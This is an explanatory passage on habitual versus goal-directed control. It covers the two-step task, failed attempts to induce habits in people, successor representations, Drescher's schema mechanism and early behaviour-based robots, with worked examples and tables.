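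The salt lever experiment shows that rats predict an outcome, but not necessarily that they choose an action for its outcome. As in the odour experiments on insects, the reward had come whatever the animals did, so the rats had no reason to think that nibbling the lever would produce salt. In Dickinson's 1986 experiments, rats had earned salt by their actions, but they did not simply work harder for it when they first needed it. Robinson and Berridge contrast such failures with their own rats' instant attraction to the lever.

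In a 1968 experiment by Krieckhaus and Wolf, rats short of salt pressed more on a lever that had previously brought them salt. This pressing may not have been goal-directed, because the lever was also a cue for salt. The salt-deprived rats in the 2013 experiment pushed their lever down more than ten times as often as on any earlier day, although pushing it had never earned them anything. A fairer test would require the rats to move away from the salt cue to get the salt, for example by pulling a chain on the opposite wall.

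## Human habits and human planning

A person who hears that the fruit on her right is poisonous can avoid it without first tasting it again or falling ill. People can therefore act as prediction-value systems, but how often they do is unclear, because the experiments seem to conflict. In a widely used laboratory task, people's choices seem to come largely from cached values. Yet researchers who try to give people habits through practice, as they do with rats, usually fail. Later work suggests that the task exaggerated the role of cached values, and that people do form habits but override them when they have time.

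### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues had 17 adults play a game of 201 short trials. On each trial, the participant first chooses between two Tibetan characters, here called A and B. Her choice takes her to either a pink or a blue second stage. A leads to pink 70 per cent of the time and to blue 30 per cent, and B does the reverse. Each second stage offers two more symbols, and the one she picks wins her either a coin or nothing.

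The 70 and 30 per cent odds stay fixed, but the chance of winning drifts separately for each of the four symbols, between 25 and 75 per cent, so she has to keep learning which symbols are currently good. The researchers explained all this to the participants beforehand, but left them to discover which character usually led to which colour.

Suppose she chooses A and lands in blue, the less likely outcome. She then picks a symbol there and wins a coin. The two kinds of control now favour different choices on the next trial.

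A system with cached action values raises the value of A because a coin followed it. If A and B both start at 0.5, a coin is worth 1 and each update moves the value halfway toward the payoff, A rises to 0.75 and B stays at 0.5, so the system chooses A again. It keeps no record of the route, so the update is the same whether or not the coin came by way of blue.

A planner raises the value of the blue symbol instead. Suppose the better symbol in each colour had a value of 0.5 and the worse one 0.25, and she had picked the better one. The coin lifts that symbol to 0.75, and the planner combines the new value with the odds:

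- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner switches to B, because B is the usual way to blue. The same arithmetic gives the other three cases.

| After choosing A | Cached values of A and B | Next choice | Planner's values of A and B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | 0.75, 0.5 | A | 0.675, 0.575 | A |
| Common transition, no coin | 0.25, 0.5 | B | 0.325, 0.425 | B |
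| Rare transition, coin | 0.75, 0.5 | A | 0.575, 0.675 | B |
| Rare transition, no coin | 0.25, 0.5 | B | 0.425, 0.325 | A |

Cached values and planning lead to different choices only after rare transitions. A person relying on cached values is more likely to repeat a choice that earned a coin after any transition, whereas a planner is less likely to repeat it if the transition was rare.

The participants showed signs of both habit and planning. Winning a coin made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Individually, 14 of the 17 showed the effect of winning, 10 showed the influence of the transition, and 7 showed both.

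Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that blends the two values of each action:

Q(a) = w × Q_planner(a) + (1 − w) × Q_cached(a)

The median w was 0.39, so cached values had a weight of 61 per cent. With that weight, A has a value of 0.68 and B 0.57 after the rare coin in the example. The participant will probably repeat A, but the margin is smaller than after a common coin, when A has a value of 0.72 and B 0.53. Participants' w varied a good deal, from 0.29 or less in a quarter of them to 0.59 or more in another quarter.

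In the 2005 model of rats, the less uncertain controller took over. Here the researchers assumed a constant blend of the two, since the drifting payments should keep both uncertainties roughly steady. They also scanned the participants' brains and found a similar blend in the ventral striatum, which many researchers had expected to track only cached values. The signal there looked more planned in participants whose choices looked more planned.

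### Muddled models

All of this assumes that participants plan with the right model of the task. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare began to doubt this when they ran their own two-step task to study habits. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recall that winning sometimes had a negative effect on their participants' choices, which neither kind of control could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract symbols and percentages with a story, an idea they took from a version for children. The signs of cached values then disappeared.

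A conference poster of the same name, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), gives figures for two such stories, one about magic carpets and one about spaceships. Both stories gave participants a reason why a choice sometimes led to the unusual place. The odds and payments were the same as in the original.

| Version | Participants | Median weight on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2011 | 17 | 0.39 |
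| Replication by Kool and colleagues, 2016 | 206 | 0.27 |
| Magic carpet story | 21 | 0.76 |
| Spaceship story | 24 | 0.79 |

The groups that heard a story were small, but the difference was large. That difference could still mean that a good story encourages people to plan when they would otherwise use cached values. Feher da Silva and Hare wanted to show the stronger claim that people who plan with a wrong model can look as if they are using cached values. They simulated agents that only planned but made one mistake. Some treated a particular first-stage symbol as if it halved their chances of winning at the second stage. Others learned more from outcomes after common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) than after rare ones (0.2).

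The values used above show the effect of the second mistake. After a common transition and a coin, the pink symbol's value rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which puts A ahead of B by 0.16. After a rare transition and a coin, the blue symbol's value rises only to 0.6, which puts A behind by 0.04. On average, a coin favours repeating A by 0.06. Without a coin, the corresponding figures are −0.10 and +0.04, which on average favour switching. For the accurate planner, the common and rare cases cancel exactly. Researchers who apply the usual analysis to this agent will find an overall effect of winning and attribute it to cached values, which the agent does not have.

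The spaceship task tested whether real people were making such mistakes. Its opening screens could look different but mean the same thing. Cached values are tied to the particular screen a participant saw and the choice made there, so if participants had relied on them, a win should have had less influence on the next trial when its opening screen looked different. The win had about as much influence as when the screen looked the same, which suggests that participants were using a model of the game, though not quite the right one.

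*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) concludes that people given detailed instructions mainly plan their choices, with little or no simple influence from cached values. It also reports that many participants misunderstand these tasks in important ways.

In *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023) confirmed that the improved instructions increased planning. But winning still had an effect of its own, which grew when conditions helped people link a particular stimulus with a particular response. Such a link forms more easily if, for example, a symbol always appears on the same side of the screen, so that the same key always selects it. A stored response explains why this matters, which misunderstanding alone doesn't obviously do.

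The task can also make behaviour look planned when it isn't. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows with simulations that small changes in design can make an agent that has only cached values produce the pattern researchers take as the mark of planning. The original task hardly rewarded planning, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out, so participants had little reason to make the effort. Neither 0.39 nor 0.79 measures how much of human behaviour is planned, because the lower figure comes from people who may have misunderstood an abstract game and the higher one from people who had an unusually clear explanation of the task.

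### Trying to give people habits

Another approach is to copy the rat experiments, with a lot of practice followed by outcome devaluation, as Tricomi and colleagues did in 2009. Hungry participants learned to press one key for a snack when they saw one abstract picture, and another key for a different snack when they saw another. One group trained for a day and the other for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and pressed again without receiving any food. The three-day group cut back less on pressing for the unwanted snack than the one-day group did.

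In 2018, this experiment, with just 31 participants, was still the only published evidence that extensive practice makes people insensitive to devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, by Sanne de Wit and colleagues, reports five failed attempts to produce the same effect, two of which closely copied the original experiment.

| Task | Participants | Shorter and longer practice |
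|---|---|---|
| Press a foot pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Press a foot pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture |
| Press a key for M&Ms or Fritos (New York) | 64 | on average 1,897 or 8,642 presses |
| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn (Amsterdam) | 51 | on average 2,105 or 11,407 presses |

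In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participant that this wrist would receive no more shocks. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist. The noise experiment gave similar figures, and people with 96 trials of practice per signal were, if anything, more flexible than those with 48. In the coin task, the researchers announced a "stock market crash" that made some coins lose points instead of earning them. They then showed the pictures in quick succession to provoke slips. People made some slips, but no more for the pictures they had practised five times as often.

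Small differences from the 2009 experiment might explain why the replications failed. De Wit's team told participants every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more food. Tricomi's three-day group had heard this only on the first day, two days before the test, while her one-day group had heard it on the day of the test. Her participants also lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have been stressful enough to weaken their planning. But an effect that disappears when someone repeats an instruction is fragile, and not much like the habits people complain about.

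The practice may also have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254. They also describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. This is how a stored rule should work, since the situation triggers the eating and the taste hardly matters. However, the experiment relied on people's own reports of how strong their habits were.

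Alternatively, the participants may have formed habits but suppressed them. Devaluation tests can't rule this out, because they show only which kind of control determined the behavior. The same problem affects research on patients. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder adjust less than others after devaluation, and psychologists had often taken this as a sign of unusually strong habits. De Wit and colleagues think it may instead reflect weak goal-directed control, which leaves ordinary habits unchecked.

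Some researchers have since reported more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes an experiment in which participants trained by playing a game on their phones instead of in a laboratory. People with longer training were less sensitive to devaluation. But those who engaged more with the game were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they got more practice and more rewards. If repetition alone built habits, they should have had the strongest ones. The paper also lists two groups besides de Wit's that failed to replicate Tricomi's result.

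### Too little time to override

If people suppress their habits, the habits should appear when they have too little time to suppress them. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes a 2019 experiment in which Hardwick and colleagues tested this. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while the other stopped once they had learned the pairs, after about 40 trials on average. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures and varied how long people had to respond.

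When people had to answer quickly, those with four days of practice pressed the old key more often than those with little practice. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the two groups did equally well. Hardwick and colleagues concluded that a habit can be ready even while a person's behaviour looks goal-directed.

A simple race between two responses would produce this pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that the old response is ready after 300 milliseconds and the correct one after 500. Someone who has to answer at 400 milliseconds presses the old key, while someone who can wait until 600 presses the correct one. After only 40 trials of practice, the old response isn't ready as early, so a rushed participant has to guess and presses the old key only as often as any other. If this account is right, practice should also affect correct answers. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite an experiment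 in which people who had practised longer took longer to give the correct new response.

The experiment is less decisive about whether the old response is stored or planned. Hardwick's team changed which key was correct but not the value of the outcome, so the experiment is more like the crossed controls than the poisoned fruit. A planner in a hurry might make the same errors if it retrieved its old belief about which key was correct before the new one, since a practised belief would come to mind faster, just as a practised movement would. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could leave the keys alone and make one of the outcomes worthless. A rushed planner would still have an accurate model of the keys, so it should hold back if it has time to take in the new value, whereas a stored response would occur anyway.

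*Does time pressure reveal habits?* compares the two kinds of test directly and finds that time pressure affects them differently. A person has to hold back a response after devaluation, but has to replace it with another after the keys change. The paper concludes that habit formation is not a single, uniform process, so a person's result on one test may not predict her result on the other.

Researchers are also trying to bring out habits without rushing people. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* claims that a single session of about an hour can produce inflexible responses and measure them separately from control. However, the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment and 30 per cent in another. They have not yet checked whether the results agree with other tests or with people's habits in daily life.

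Brain imaging gives some independent support for a separate habit process in people. In Tricomi's scans, activity in the posterior putamen, part of the striatum, increased with practice, though it isn't clear that this activity made people insensitive to devaluation. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (Johri, Kluen and colleagues, 2026) reports that patterns of activity in the same area can distinguish the two kinds of control.

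### The successor representation

A person who adjusts when the value of an outcome changes may be using a successor representation, a store of likely future states, rather than working through the consequences of her action step by step. The same mechanism might explain how rats adjust to a devalued food.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines it as a table M. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to state s′ for someone who starts in s and behaves as usual, with later visits counting for less:

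M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ × I(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s]

Here t counts steps from the start, I is 1 if the person is in s′ at step t and 0 if not, and γ is the discount on later steps. If each state has a fixed reward R, the value of a starting state is then a single sum:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

*Reward Bases* shows how this relates to single steps. Let T be the table of probabilities for one step. Multiplying T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, multiplying again gives three, and so on. The successor table adds all of these together:

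M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

In this formula, I is the identity table, which counts the starting state. Once the terms are added up, M no longer shows which steps produced an entry. A commuter who relies on such a table knows that turning left at the church usually leads to the office, but not that the route depends on a bridge. If her employer moves her desk to a building near the station, she can look up which turn usually leads there. But if she hears on the radio that the bridge is closed, her entry for the left turn doesn't change, so she still turns left.

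*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that exploits this weakness. People first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. For example, picture 1 leads to 3, then 5, then $10, and picture 2 leads to 4, then 6, then $1. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with one of two changes. In *reward revaluation*, the order of the pictures stays the same, but 5 now brings $1 and 6 brings $10. In *transition revaluation*, the rewards stay with their pictures, but 3 now leads to 6, and 4 leads to 5. Finally, the participants say whether they would rather start from 1 or 2. Either change makes 2 the better start.

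The three methods give different answers. With γ = 1 for simplicity, they value the two starting pictures as follows:

| Method | Before the change (1 and 2) | Rewards swapped | Transitions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | $10, $1 | $10, $1 (chooses 1) | $10, $1 (chooses 1) |
| Successor representation | $10, $1 | $1, $10 (chooses 2) | $10, $1 (chooses 1) |
| Step-by-step planning | $10, $1 | $1, $10 (chooses 2) | $1, $10 (chooses 2) |

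The cached values fail in both cases because the participant never returns to pictures 1 and 2. The successor representation handles the new rewards, since M(1, 5) is still 1 and the reward for 5 is now $1. But when the transitions change, the participant learns only that 3 now leads to 6. Her entry for picture 1 still points to 5, and she won't correct it until she starts from 1 again.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. People relying only on cached values would be unable to adjust to either change, while people who planned flawlessly would adjust equally well to both. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues call this way of choosing a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

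A planner might show the same difference if changed transitions were harder to learn or remember than changed rewards. Asking participants what now follows picture 3 would help test this, since a person who knows the answer and still prefers picture 1 isn't using what they know. The successor representation also can't fully explain the choices of people who do adjust to changed transitions. They must at least sometimes combine the single steps, either when they choose or beforehand.

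The two-step task can't distinguish between these methods, because its transition odds never change. Someone who has stored "A usually ends in pink, B usually ends in blue" will switch to B after choosing A, landing in blue and winning a coin, just as a planner does. So even the participants who heard the magic-carpet story may have been using a compiled outcome model.

### Are two kinds of control enough?

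Many researchers have treated habits as cached values and goal-directed action as planning with a model. The experiments described here gave conflicting results about planning, but none supports the idea that cached values are habits. If that idea were right, people who rely more on cached values in the two-step task should adjust less after devaluation. De Wit and colleagues cite two experiments that compared people's results on both tests. People who planned more in the two-step task adjusted better, but reliance on cached values made no difference. In an exploratory analysis of the phone-game experiment, cached-value learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, while planning was associated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour.

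One reason may be that a cached value falls when the payoffs get worse, whereas an everyday habit can grow just because a person keeps doing the same thing. Participants in the original two-step experiment also tended to repeat their first choice whether or not they had won, and the researchers had to model this tendency separately. The tendency to repeat is closer to the plain rule "go right" than cached values are.

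The controllers may also train each other. Daw and colleagues suggest that errors in a planner's predictions could train the system that stores responses, which would then store the planner's choices and repeat them without further planning. Some computer programs similarly use simulated experience from a model to improve cached values between actions. A person could likewise work out after a rare coin that B is now the better choice, store that conclusion, and look it up on the next trial. Her choice would look planned, and in a sense would be, but she would not be forecasting when she acted.

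Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine make a more radical proposal, which removes cached values altogether. As Morris and Cushman (2019) describe it in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, all evaluation happens in planning, and habits are sequences of actions that practice has joined into one unit. The planner selects the whole sequence, which then runs without further evaluation. *Hierarchical Action Control* also argues that goals and habits work together rather than compete, with goal-directed control at the higher level.

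This view offers another explanation for the apparent cached values in the two-step task. Someone who has just won by pressing left and then right may repeat the pair as a unit, whichever colour the first press brought up. Her first choice would then depend on the reward but not on the transition. She should also sometimes press right at the second stage even when the colour that appears makes this a poor choice, which cached values for each symbol would not predict. The explanation suits the original task less well than some other versions, because the original's second-stage symbols changed sides at random, so repeating a pair of key presses would have been of little use.

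By the definitions used here, such a person is a prediction-value system whose available actions include whole routines. She may choose to make tea because she predicts what will result, then put sugar in her guest's cup because the routine includes sugar, although he told her a minute ago that he has given it up. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*. Their 60 participants acquired a habitual sequence of actions while also pursuing goals, which sometimes required the same action as the sequence and sometimes a different one. This lets the researchers measure the influence of habits and goals at the same time, which devaluation does not.

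People also seem to regulate how much they plan. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found that people relied more on habit when planning took more effort for the same reward. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) asked whether people can learn which strategy suits their environment, and concluded that its demands do guide the choice between habit and planning. This regulation may itself be a habit. Someone who has learned that planning helps in one game but not in another could store the rule "in this game, think ahead", a situation-action rule whose response is to start predicting.

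Hare and Feher da Silva conclude that people form a wide variety of models, and that a simple division into two can't explain what they do in the two-step task. This is well supported as a claim about how many mechanisms people have. Cached values, repeated responses, successor predictions and joined sequences all differ, and a theory that assigns each to one of two systems will make wrong predictions. But each stores the results of some earlier process, and researchers tell them apart by changing something and seeing whether the person's next action changes too. As with rats, the contrast between looking up an action and working it out from its consequences therefore still applies to a single choice, though not to a whole person or even to a whole task such as making tea.

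## Drescher's schema mechanism

Gary Drescher's schema mechanism is a computer program that starts with almost no knowledge of its simulated world and learns what each of its actions brings about. It stores its predictions in a form people can read, so experimenters can inspect them. With a rat or a person, they have to infer from behaviour whether it is predicting the results of an action.

Drescher used Jean Piaget's account of the first two years of life as a specification. In his 1980 proposal, Drescher explains that Piaget had described what the mechanism of infant intelligence does but not what is inside it, and that he wanted to fill this gap. He treated Piaget's theory as a plausible hypothesis, not an established fact. The theory was useful to him because it listed the normal stages of development. Infants make mistakes that look bizarre to adults, so without such a list an engineer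 couldn't tell whether a program that made strange mistakes was developing properly.

Piaget's schemas are units of behaviour and knowledge, and the earliest ones are reflexes, such as a newborn closing her hand when something touches her palm. At first, the infant does not connect sight with touch, and she may lose interest in an object as soon as it leaves her view. Drescher kept the word "schema" but gave it a more exact meaning.

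### Schemas and rules

A schema in Drescher's program consists of a context, an action and a result. One schema, in plain words, is "touch on the left of the hand / grasp / holding something". It means that if something is touching the left side of the robot's hand, where its fingers are, and the robot closes the hand, the robot will be holding something. The program also records each schema's reliability, which is how often the result has followed when the robot took the action in that context, with recent trials counting for more.

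Reliability is therefore an estimate of P(o | s, a), with the situation and the outcome reduced to a few features. The context leaves out whatever seems to make no difference, and the result can leave out other changes that the action causes.

The newborn's reflex has the first two parts of a schema, a touch and a closing hand. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of programs inspired by Piaget, compares schemas to the condition–action rules that make up programs called production systems. Schemas are written much like these rules, but Ramstad stresses that a schema is not an instruction for the robot to act when the context holds. Holmes and Isbell make the same point about their later version of the program in *Schema Learning* (2004).

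Suppose two robots have both stored the schema "touch / grasp / holding". The first uses it as a situation-action rule, so it closes its hand whenever something touches the hand, and the third part of the schema has no effect. The second uses the schema to predict that grasping when something touches its hand will lead to holding it. This robot closes its hand when holding something would be valuable, and the same prediction gives it a reason not to when an empty hand would be better.

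The difference between a schema and a situation-action rule matters most when the result is bad. "Cliff on the left / move left / fall" is one of the most useful schemas an agent could have, but the rule "cliff on the left / move left" would make the agent fall. Predictions about what happens if the agent grasps or moves away after touching something can also both be true, even though the rules "touch / grasp" and "touch / move away" conflict.

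### Marginal attribution

The robot's world is a grid of 7 by 7 squares, seen from above. The robot has a body that can't move, a hand that can reach nine squares, and an eye that covers 25 squares at a time and sees the middle five in detail. Only one of the two loose objects is within reach. At each step, the robot takes one of ten actions: it moves its hand or its eye one square in any of four directions, or it opens or closes its hand. The robot then receives about 140 on-or-off signals, called items. The program is not told what any item means or which actions affect it.

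Drescher's learning method, *marginal attribution*, examines one item at a time because the program could not test every context. A context can require each of the 140 items to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁴⁰ combinations, or about 6 × 10⁶⁶. The program first looks for results that are more frequent with an action than without it, and then for the context that makes each result reliable.

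The program begins with ten bare schemas, one for each action, with no context or result. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the robot takes 1,000 random actions with an empty hand, and 100 of them are grasps. Suppose also that its world contains a light that sometimes comes on by itself.

| Result | After a grasp | After any other action |
|---|---|---|
| Hand is holding something | 8 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
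| Light comes on | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 |

The light comes on after 5 per cent of grasps and 5 per cent of other actions, so the program ignores it. Holding something follows 8 per cent of grasps and no other action, so the program creates the schema "grasp / holding". This schema is wrong 92 per cent of the time, but at this stage it only has to show that grasping makes a difference. The method can therefore find results that are rare overall but reliable in the right circumstances.

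The program then looks for those circumstances by comparing how often the schema succeeds when each item is on and when it is off. Suppose something was touching the left side of the hand at 10 of the 100 grasps. The robot ended up holding something in 8 of those 10 and in none of the other 90. The program adds the touch to the context, and the new schema has a reliability of 0.8 instead of 0.08.

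The two failures might have occurred because the hand was already closed and couldn't pick anything up. The program applies the same test to the new schema, so with enough more trials it could add "hand open" to the context as well. It keeps the older, vaguer schema but stops refining it with trials that the new one covers.

To save memory, the program keeps a small counter for each schema and item instead of full counts. The counter starts at 0 and runs from −15 to 15, and the program alternates between trials with the item on and trials with it off. A success with the item on moves the counter up, a success with the item off moves it down, and a failure changes nothing. A move away from zero is 2 points, while a move back toward zero is 3 points but stops at zero. When the counter reaches 15, the program adds the item to the context. In the example, the eight successful grasps are just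 enough, as long as the robot also grasps at nothing between them. If the counter reaches −15, the program requires the item to be off. Because the moves back toward zero are larger, the counters of irrelevant items tend to stay near zero, so a run of luck is less likely to produce a false schema.

Because the program examines items one at a time, it can miss items that matter only in combination. Suppose a door opens only when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. The door opens in half of all trials whether the first switch is on or off, and the same is true of the second. Neither switch seems to matter, so the program adds neither.

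Holmes and Isbell also found that the first comparison missed many real effects in simulated worlds whose structure they knew. This can happen when several actions have the same effect. If pushing and pulling are the only actions and each opens a door half the time, the door opens no more often with pushing than without it. They instead created a schema whenever a result had followed an action often enough, and relied on the search for contexts to make the schema accurate.

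### New concepts

Some results depend on facts that the robot's senses don't detect. Each loose object rests in one of four places and moves to the next after 200 steps on average. If the robot turns its eye to one of these places, it finds the object there about a quarter of the time. While the robot is looking elsewhere, no item indicates whether the object is there.

But if the robot saw the object a moment ago, the object is probably still there. If the object has a 1 in 200 chance of moving at each step, the probability that it hasn't moved after ten steps is (199/200)¹⁰, or about 0.95.

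When a schema is unreliable in general but reliable soon after a success, the program creates a *synthetic item*, a new signal that means "this schema would succeed now". The item turns on when the robot looks and sees the object, and off when it looks and doesn't. If nothing updates the item for as long as it usually stays on or off, the program marks it as unknown. Other schemas can include the item in their contexts and results.

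The robot can thus record that an object is somewhere it isn't looking, which infants in Piaget's first stages seem unable to do. In his 1991 book, Drescher argues that the program reproduces several early steps toward the idea that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

The use of typical durations is a weak point. Holmes and Isbell tested Drescher's method in flip, a small world with a hidden state that the program has to infer. The program's predictions were wrong 39.9 per cent of the time without synthetic items and 42.6 per cent with them, because it kept the items on after the hidden state had changed. In Holmes and Isbell's own version, other schemas predict when a synthetic item will change. Adding synthetic items to this version cut its error rate from 33.1 to 2.0 per cent.

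### Values and goals

A robot with only schemas can predict results but has no reason to prefer one to another. Drescher's design therefore assigns values to states. Ramstad explains that a state's value depends on the state itself and on what the robot can easily reach from it, so value spreads back from a goal to the states that lead to it.

Suppose the designer assigns a value of 10 to a certain taste. The robot has the schema "touch / grasp / holding", with a reliability of 0.8, and another, "holding / bring to mouth / taste", with a reliability of 0.9. If we ignore the cost of acting, holding the object is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and touching it is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The robot now has a reason to move its hand toward the object, although the designer assigned no value to touching things.

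The design includes two kinds of passed-on value. *Instrumental* value belongs to a step toward the robot's current goal and disappears when the goal does. *Delegated* value lasts longer and belongs to states that tend to make good things easier to get, as having money does for people. If the taste becomes unpleasant, recalculating along the chain immediately removes the value of holding the object. But if the program has stored a delegated value for holding it, that value stays too high until something updates it, like a cached action value.

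The program can also turn a goal into an action. If chains of reliable schemas usually lead to a result from wherever the robot is, the program creates a *composite action* for reaching that result. In Ramstad's version, a chain can have up to five schemas, and the product of their reliabilities must be at least 0.75. A chain of three schemas qualifies if each has a reliability of 0.95 (a product of 0.86), but not if each has a reliability of 0.9 (0.73).

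When the robot performs a composite action, the program selects whichever schemas lead to the goal from the current situation. "Move the hand to the mouth" may therefore take different steps each time, unlike the joined sequences of actions that some psychologists identify with human habits. The program treats a composite action like any other, so it can learn what else the action causes and use it in longer chains.

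Drescher's program alternated between pursuing valuable states and trying out its newer schemas. It needed to try them out because it couldn't learn the effect of an action it never took.

### What the simulated robot learned

The original program ran for about a day on its parallel computer. It first learned that closing the hand leaves the hand closed. It then learned how to grasp objects, how the hand moves from each position to the next, and how eye movements shift what the robot sees. When the eye moves one square to the left, for example, a stationary object appears one square further to the right. The program needed 80 schemas to cover every such shift and built 55 of them.

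With composite actions, the robot also learned to move its hand to an object it could see and to turn its eye toward something it was touching. Its synthetic items served as a map of where there was something to see or touch. Other schemas connected sight and touch, so the robot could predict that an object it had felt in a certain place would be visible there.

According to Ramstad, the order of these discoveries closely matched Piaget's stages. The match is less impressive because Drescher had planned from the start to use those stages to evaluate and revise the program.

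Ramstad rebuilt the program to find out whether the results came from Drescher's published ideas or from some undocumented detail. He asked Drescher about points that the thesis and the book left unclear, and ran his version 20 times with different random actions. He left out values, and his program only noted when it would have created a composite action. As a result, he could not test 10 of the 22 kinds of result he had identified in Drescher's work, including touching what the robot sees. He found 11 of the other 12. Whether he missed the twelfth may depend on how it is defined, since Drescher's thesis and book give different examples of it.

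| What the program learned | Runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Grasping leaves the hand closed | 20 |
| Grasping can leave the hand holding something | 19 |
| This is more likely if something is touching the left of the hand | 18 |
| Grasping leaves the hand closed more reliably if the hand was open before | 9 |

The last discovery surprised Ramstad. In his simulation, a timer opens a closed hand after three steps. The hand may therefore open a moment after the robot grasps if it was already closed, but it will stay closed for a while if it was open beforehand. The program was given no information about the timer, and in 11 of the 20 runs it did not discover the timer's effect.

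Ramstad concludes that the program showed an incredible amount of understanding. But it had to learn separately for each square that objects shift right when the eye moves left, which is a single fact to a person. Ramstad's runs produced on average only 41 of the 80 schemas for such shifts, so the robot could predict what would happen to an object in one square but not in the square beside it.

This would also make the program slow to adapt to crossed controls. If someone swapped the commands for moving the eye left and right, up to 40 schemas would become wrong, and the robot would have to discover this separately for each one. If the value of a taste changed, only one number would have to change, apart from any delegated values. The program has the parts of a prediction-value system, but its outcome model can be nearly as laborious to correct as a table of rules.

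Ramstad also points out that neither the thesis nor the book measures how well the robot reached valuable states, so the published results are mainly evidence of prediction. *Paying Attention to What's Important* (Foner 1994), an MIT thesis for which Drescher was a reader, tested whether the predictions were useful by setting goals for a modified version of the program, such as bringing the hand next to an object. An agent that had learned the effects of its actions typically reached a goal in no more than a tenth as many steps as one that was not allowed to learn.

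### The cost of the statistics

Marginal attribution avoids searching through all possible contexts, but it still requires checking every schema against every item for connections. Ramstad limited his program to 3,600 schemas. With 140 items, that makes about half a million pairs, before the program adds any synthetic items. Ten of his 20 runs stopped early because they reached the schema limit, and eight because they ran out of room for combinations of items. Only two completed the planned 10,000 steps. A full run took about two and a half days on his workstation, or more than 20 seconds for each action in a world of 49 squares. Drescher's own runs ended when the memory was full, at about 7,400 schemas in the version described in the book.

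Foner estimates that the work grows roughly with the square of the problem's size, because a larger problem has both more signals and more stored knowledge to compare them with. The number of sensors usually stays fixed, but the program keeps adding schemas, which slows it down.

His remedy was to limit the program's attention at each step to some of the signals, and to the schemas related to what the robot senses now or is expected to sense next. Foner points out that animals are selective too. A rat that feels ill readily connects the illness with something it ate, but hardly ever with a light or a bell. Researchers rely on this tendency when they devalue a rat's food by making the animal ill.

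Foner reports that these restrictions greatly reduced the computation without making the learned knowledge worse, and that the program needed only slightly more experience. However, the program may never detect a connection outside its focus. Foner accepts this because most such connections, such as one between a patch of skin and a flash in one corner of the eye, would be of no use to the animal.

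Holmes and Isbell also had to impose limits when they applied schemas to recordings of Japanese vowels. They allowed at most three conditions in a context, deleted schemas that were much less reliable than the ones they came from, and switched off synthetic items. With these limits, the trained program wrongly predicted the next value of a sound feature 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 30.3 per cent for a guess that the value would not change.

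## Game-playing programs with and without search

Programs that play chess or Go can choose a move by search, examining possible continuations, or they can play the move a trained neural network outputs. Researchers can run the same program both ways and measure the difference. They can also inspect and alter the numbers inside the network to find out whether it looks ahead on its own.

### Brooks and Kirsh

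In the late 1980s, while Drescher was writing a program at MIT that learned to predict, Rodney Brooks was building robots there that acted without predicting anything. Brooks held that reasoning through possibilities takes a lot of work and is usually unnecessary, because a creature can find out what to do by looking in the right place at the right time. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) presents the challenge as the claim that perhaps 97 per cent of human activity uses kinds of control that we share with insects.

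Kirsh illustrates the design with an imaginary insect that eats sugar and has slow predators. It has separate modules for feeding, moving, running away and stopping short, and each responds to its own cue. When something looms ahead, the stopping module overrides the others. Because the designer wired in the order of priority, the insect seems to choose among several goals without ever predicting what its actions would do. This is a situation-action system with many rules running at once, and the fixed order solves Minsky's problem of conflicting rules.

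This kind of control works when the present scene contains enough information to pick a safe action. In Kirsh's example, a jigsaw puzzle, a player can see whether a piece fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to look ahead. In chess, which he puts at the opposite end of the scale, a capture that looks good can lose the game three moves later.

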